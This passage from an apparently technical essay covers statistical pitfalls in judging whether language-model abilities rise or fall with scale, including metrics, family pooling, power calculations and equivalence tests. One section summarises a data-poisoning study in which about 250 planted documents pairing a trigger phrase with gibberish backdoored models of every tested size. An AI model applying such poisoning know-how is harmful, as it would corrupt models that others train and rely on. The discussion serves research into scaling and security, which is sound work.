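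A continuous metric can mislead as well. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues objected to the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. On a four-choice test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that some abilities still appeared only below a certain pretraining loss, even with continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters of training runs, described earlier, are a similar case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases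 of emergence but not all of them.

The probability of the right answer is smoother than accuracy, but it measures something different. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, calculated how strongly each question's score correlates with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Dividing by the total probability of all the options cut this share to 40%, and converting the result to accuracy lowered it further. The correlations weaken because these scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right answer's probability rises from 1% to 4% as models grow, while a wrong option's rises from 0.5% to 6%, log-probability improves but accuracy falls. A researcher should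 therefore report both metrics and base the claim on whichever one it is about.

When small models score near zero, their order is mostly noise and a real trend can be invisible. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi, a controlled series of models with twelve training budgets, on GSM8K. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached 10^22 operations. When the models were shown a worked solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. The researchers also tried a second kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token, and fitted one curve for accuracy to hint strength and compute. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations, this curve predicted the 10^23 model's accuracy, 25.9%, to within three points. A standard curve's prediction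 was 13 points too low. The method depends on hints acting like extra scale, and its curve cannot represent a U-shaped trend.

Ceilings cause problems at high scores. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, so a plateau there is not evidence that ability has stopped improving.

### Putting several families together

Pooling model families without allowing for their differences can reverse a trend. Suppose a second, better-trained family has models of 8, 32, 128 and 512 billion parameters that score 80%, 77%, 76% and 72%. In both this family and the running example, scores fall by 2.5 points per fourfold increase in size. A single line fitted to all eight scores rises by 2.6 points for the same increase, because the better family also has the larger models.

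The remedy is to give each family f its own starting level:

accuracy = a_f + b × log N + noise.

The shared slope b is then −2.5, with a 95% interval from −3.9 to −1.1. The interval from the running example alone was −7.5 to +2.5. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that both families have the same slope and the same amount of noise. With a separate slope b_f for each family, the intervals widen to about ±2.4 points.

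Fitting a separate slope for each family is often impractical. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto let slope and intercept vary by family and noted that such fits often rest on three to five models. In *Sloth* (2024), Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues share slopes across families and let the intercept absorb data quality, post-training and other hidden differences. They count a base model and its instruction-trained version as belonging to different families. Even a simple family intercept helps a lot with prediction. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a baseline with only compute and family intercepts slightly outperformed the paper's more elaborate model.

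Assuming a shared slope is risky when the question is which direction the trend goes, since families can trend in opposite directions, as gpt-oss and Qwen3.6 did in the agent tests described in the first section. Even when families trend in the same direction, their slopes can vary widely. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the error of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in five families. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76, 0.79, 0.86, 0.89 or 0.93, depending on the family. If these five are a random sample of families and their log slopes follow a bell curve, the average multiplier is 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.94, which is good evidence that error falls on average. For a sixth family, the 95% interval is 0.65 to 1.09, so its error might not fall at all. The number of families limits the precision of this forecast,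 and adding more sizes within the same five would do little to improve it.

Family intercepts remove only the differences that all of a family's models share, so they can't correct for a change in training recipe between its small and large models. If several developers distil their small models and use reinforcement learning for their largest, the same false effect of size will appear in each of their families. Agreement across families, as in the vision-language study, therefore doesn't rule out this error.

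## How many sizes, test items and training runs are enough?

A power calculation shows how large a trend had to be for a study like the running example to detect it, and what detecting a smaller trend would have required.

Number the sizes from 1 to k, equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, and suppose expected accuracy changes by the same amount at every step and by Δ in total. Each size has r training runs, and each run answers its own n questions. The variance of the average score at one size is then

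V = (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)/r,

where τ is again the run-to-run standard deviation. The true slope is Δ/(k − 1) per step, and the fitted slope has variance V divided by k(k² − 1)/12, the sum of the squared distances of the sizes from their midpoint. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives the expected z-value:

z = Δ√(g/V), where g = k(k + 1)/(12(k − 1)).

A one-sided 5% test has power Φ(z − 1.645), so 80% power requires a z of 2.49. Solving for the number of items gives

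n = p(1 − p)/(rgΔ²/6.18 − τ²).

With four sizes, g is 0.556. If accuracy is near 50% and training noise is zero, detecting a steady 10-point change takes about 280 test items per size. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,100, because halving the change quadruples the number of items needed. A two-sided test needs 27% more items. If all the models answer the same questions and disagree as often as in the running example, the one-sided figures fall to about 160 and 650.

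If τ² is larger than rgΔ²/6.18, the formula's denominator is negative and no number of test items is enough. The next table gives the number of test items each run needs for 80% power to detect a 5-point change over four model sizes.

| τ, in points | 1 run per size | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,110 | 560 | 370 | 220 |
| 1 | 2,010 | 720 | 440 | 240 |
| 2 | impossible | 5,070 | 910 | 350 |
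| 3 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 1,120 |

With a τ of 2 points and one run per size, power for the 5-point change can't exceed about 59%. Two runs per size raise the limit to 84%. With a τ of 5 points, which is plausible for tasks that some runs learn and others don't, it would take 12 runs per size to reach a similar limit.

These figures assume that the researcher already knows τ. Estimating it from the same study reduces power. With one run per size, the only estimate comes from the scatter around the line, and the 59% limit falls to about 35%. With two runs per size, the differences between paired runs provide an estimate, and the limit is about 70%. With three runs, it is about 90%.

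If the true decline in the running example were 7.5 points in total, as fitted, a study with 300 shared items would detect a difference between the checkpoints 82% of the time. With a τ of 2 points, the same study would detect an effect of training only 59% of the time.

Published advice on benchmark size mostly concerns comparing two models. Miller gives a formula for this case, calculates in one example that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The formula needs little change for trends. A line through four sizes needs about 90% as many items per model as a comparison of the smallest and largest alone, if all pairs of models are equally correlated. With three sizes there is no saving, because the middle model has no weight in the slope. Miller also shows that on a benchmark of 198 questions, going from one answer per question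 to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Sizes, items or runs at equal cost

Testing is usually cheaper than training, so a researcher should first add test items until item sampling error is small compared with τ. After that, the money has to go into training more models. Lourie and colleagues point out that training cost grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion to size. One run at 1 billion parameters then costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million. In a series spaced like the running example, each model costs 16 times as much as the one before, and the largest takes 94% of the budget.

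The next table compares ways to improve such a study. The true change is 5 points over the original four sizes, τ is known to be 2 points, and every run has its own questions.

| Design | Extra training cost | Power, 300 items per run | Power, 3,000 items | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at each of four sizes | none | 28% | 52% | 59% |
| Three sizes added between the four | 25% | 35% | 64% | 71% |
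| Four more runs of each of the three smaller models | 25% | 41% | 73% | 80% |
| A second run of every model | 100% | 44% | 77% | 84% |
| A fifth size, a quarter of the smallest | almost none | 44% | 77% | 84% |

Repeating the training runs of only the smaller models gives most of the benefit of repeating them all, for a quarter of the extra compute. That saving depends on how training compute grows with model size. In a family like Pythia, where every size trains on the same amount of data, the same extra runs would double the total compute. Repeating only the smaller models also leaves the largest with a single run, and a bad run at that size distorts the estimated trend the most.

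The bottom row appears to add a lot of power for little compute, but it assumes that the trend continues to smaller models. A model that small may perform at chance, and small models are also the hardest to tune. Inserting sizes between the existing ones adds less power, but it's the only option in the table that shows more of the curve's shape within the original range. If the trend were certain to be a straight line, runs at the middle sizes would be wasted. Ignoring compute, eight runs would give a power limit of 97% if split between the two end sizes, 84% with two at each of four sizes, and 75% with one at each of eight.

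### Why a U-shape needs more of everything

Suppose accuracy falls by 5 points from the first size to the third, then rises by 5 points at the fourth. Without training noise, the fall-and-rise test described earlier needs about 1,950 items per size for 80% power, compared with 1,100 for a steady 5-point decline. It needs more because it corrects for two possible troughs, each part compares two scores instead of pooling all four, and both parts have to succeed in the same study.

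Training noise makes the difference larger. With a τ of 2 points and one run per size, power cannot exceed about 26%, compared with 59% for the decline. Three runs per size give just under 80% power, so the study needs four, whereas the decline needed two. It should also have more sizes, at least five, so that there are two models on each side of the trough.

### Claiming that size makes no difference

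A non-significant result, such as the rank test's p-value of 0.33 in the running example, doesn't show that performance is "robust to scale".

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no trend. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, such as 5 points over the whole range. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least that large in either direction. Two one-sided tests must both reject it, one ruling out a rise of 5 points or more and the other a fall of that size. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the running example, the 90% interval from the fitted line runs from an 18-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the data could support "no trend" only with a margin of about 18 points or more.

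Showing equivalence within a margin takes more data than detecting a trend as large as that margin. If the true change is zero and the margin is 5 points, four sizes need about 1,540 items each for 80% power. With a τ of 2 points and one run per size, power can't exceed 17%, and reaching 80% requires at least three runs per size. The test covers only the slope, so a symmetrical U-shaped curve would pass it. A claim that performance is flat requires showing that the difference between every pair of sizes is inside the margin.

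The best-known recent claim of this kind is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

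After training, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much less predictable the models' text became, using the standard measure, perplexity. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, even though the documents' share of training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

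Souly and colleagues argue for constancy mainly from how closely the curves for different sizes overlap. Their design also limits how large any change could be, without a formal test. If 100 documents are too few at every size and 250 are enough, the number required can't have changed by more than a factor of 2.5 while model size grew by a factor of 22. The data clearly rule out the 22-fold increase that percentage-based poisoning predicts, but not slow growth. If the number required grows with model size N as N^β, β could be as high as 0.3, and a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would then need about four times as many documents. That would still be a tiny number, so the security conclusion would hold even then.

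Three successes from three seeds at one size are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. Pooling all four sizes gives twelve successes out of twelve and lowers the bound to 22%, but this assumes that the failure rate is the same at every size, which is close to the question being tested.

In fine-tuning experiments, the researchers varied the amount of clean data instead of the model's size and fitted equations to the attack's success rate. The equation for Llama 3.1 implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by three or four, so "near-constant" is a better description than "constant". The researchers warn that other equations could fit about as well.

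### How many models to train for a scaling fit

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* concludes that "5 models is a safe bet" and that more would make the results more robust. This is based on over 1,000 scaling laws fitted to losses from 485 published models. The fitted curve has five parameters, so five final losses alone would leave no data for estimating the noise. Five models can be enough because the fits also use checkpoints from throughout each training run, except the earliest ones. In three families (GPT-3, Gopher and OPT), the smallest four models were enough to predict the largest one's loss to within 10%. But losses from otherwise identical models can differ by up to about 4%, which limits the accuracy of any such forecast.

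The guide recommends training more sizes instead of repeating seeds, since each new size also brings a new seed. This is sensible for forecasting a loss that everyone expects to fall smoothly, but it suits a disputed trend less well, because without repeats the researcher can't tell a bend in the curve from a bad run. In the guide's own data, for example, including the 2.8B Pythia model made forecasts worse, and cross-validation didn't identify models like this as outliers. Repeats are easy when training takes little compute. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and fitted its laws to the averages.

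Lourie and colleagues prefer a few widely separated sizes to many close together. Their comparison of normalization layers used three sizes, two to fit the curve and one to check it, with at least 128 hyperparameter configurations at each. They also derive how to divide compute between sizes when the goal is a forecast. Suppose there are four sizes, each needing four times as much compute per run as the last, and the forecast is for the next size in the series. The largest should then get about 80% as many tuning runs as the second-largest, and so about three times as much compute. The second-smallest needs only one run because it has no weight in the forecast. They haven't yet tried this plan in practice.

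Another approach is to choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, track several curves that fit the results so far and pick the run that should most reduce uncertainty about the large models, allowing for its cost. On 65 scaling laws, this was often nearly as accurate as using every available run, while spending about 10% of the budget. The procedure starts with 2.5 cheap runs per fitted parameter, which is five for a straight line and seven or eight for a power law with an offset, so a typical series of model sizes would have barely enough runs for this first step.

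Choosing runs well is hard. *SLDBench v2* (2026) tested eight AI agent systems on discovering scaling laws. Given all the results, they predicted held-out targets with a median R² of 0.72 to 0.75. When they had to choose the experiments themselves and run them within a budget, the median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents favoured runs that used little of the budget, which sometimes meant leaving out conditions that the forecast depended on.

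Even dozens of runs may not be enough for a distant forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method, and extended them to 300 times the largest training budget. The computing needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimization of the standard fits, which were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

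Five models may be enough to predict loss a few steps ahead but far too few to establish whether a noisy benchmark score rises or falls with scale. The reporting checklist in Li and colleagues' survey of scaling papers covers the number of models trained, their sizes and the amount of training data. These details at least let readers judge which of the two tasks a study was equipped for.

### Non-monotone doses in toxicology

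Toxicologists have argued for years about curves that change direction over a handful of doses. This matters because safety limits normally assume that a lower dose does less harm. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, note that hundreds of studies of chemicals that interfere with hormones have reported non-monotone responses. Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, proposed criteria for judging the strength of the evidence for such a response.

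A later report for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) turned this kind of judgement into six checkpoints, based on plots and statistics. To pass one of them, the apparent curve must have exactly two directions, which excludes zigzags and curves that only level off. Of 179 studies, 10 passed all six checkpoints and 36 passed five, according to COT (2021), a discussion draft for the UK's Committee on Toxicity that doesn't represent the committee's views.

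EFSA's scientific committee then examined the data sets that had passed most of the checkpoints. In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), the committee confirmed non-monotone responses in certain studies and considered them particularly relevant to effects that work through receptors, the molecules that hormones bind to. According to the Food Packaging Forum's news report on the opinion, *EFSA* (2021), the committee found no "gold standard" for the statistics. It advised more testing at low doses where a reversal seems possible and called for internationally agreed guidance.

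Most papers on U-shaped scaling provide less evidence than the checkpoints require, and few studies passed them all. Some reversals did survive, however, so it would have been wrong to assume that every dip was noise. The checkpoints also covered mechanism, which should count when judging the distractor-task explanation of U-shaped scaling. The practical advice is harder to follow for language models. A toxicologist can add low doses without paying more per animal, but in a series of model sizes only the small models are cheap to add, and the claim that performance recovers depends on the most expensive ones.

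EFSA's review of bisphenol A, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, suggests that the controversy over the chemical may be partly due to a lack of studies designed to capture low-dose effects. Similarly, most of the evidence on U-shaped scaling comes from model series that nobody designed to test for it.

### Strict control or labelled exploration

The case for strict error control is that people often repeat trend claims without their caveats. A policy or research programme may rest on "larger models do worse", and few readers will check how many sizes were tested. A false trend is also expensive to correct, because refuting it requires new models.

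The argument for looser reporting is that strict standards would exclude most of this literature. With only four sizes, a test based on order alone can't reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, and few groups can afford repeated runs. If they publish only significant trends, the published slopes will be exaggerated and the null results will go unreported. In safety work, ignoring an early sign of a dangerous trend may also be a worse mistake than investigating a false one. Zoeller and Vandenberg make a related point about chemicals. Regulators assume that doses below the lowest one with an observed effect are harmless, but those doses may have effects too small for the study to detect.

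Both sides are right about different drawbacks, and a calculation shows how these trade off. Suppose performance truly falls by 5 points on 100 of 1,000 tasks and is flat on the rest. A researcher tests all 1,000 with one training run at each of four model sizes, a known τ of 2 points and unlimited test items.

| Rule for reporting a decline | Real declines found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.005 | 24 | 4 or 5 |
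| p below 0.05 | 59 | 45 |
| p below 0.20 | 85 | 180 |
| p below 0.20, then below 0.05 in a held-out series | 50 | 9 |

The strictest rule gives a trustworthy list of declines but misses three-quarters of the real ones. The loosest rule finds most of the real declines, but two-thirds of its list is false. Screening with the loosest rule and then testing the declines it flags on new models gives a list about as trustworthy as the strictest rule's and twice as long.

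This favours publishing exploratory trends if someone follows them up. To make that possible, researchers need to report enough information with the label "exploratory", including how many tasks they looked at and the scores on those that showed no trend. A paper that calls a trend exploratory in its limitations section but states it as a fact in its title has the drawbacks of the loose rule without the benefit of the second test.
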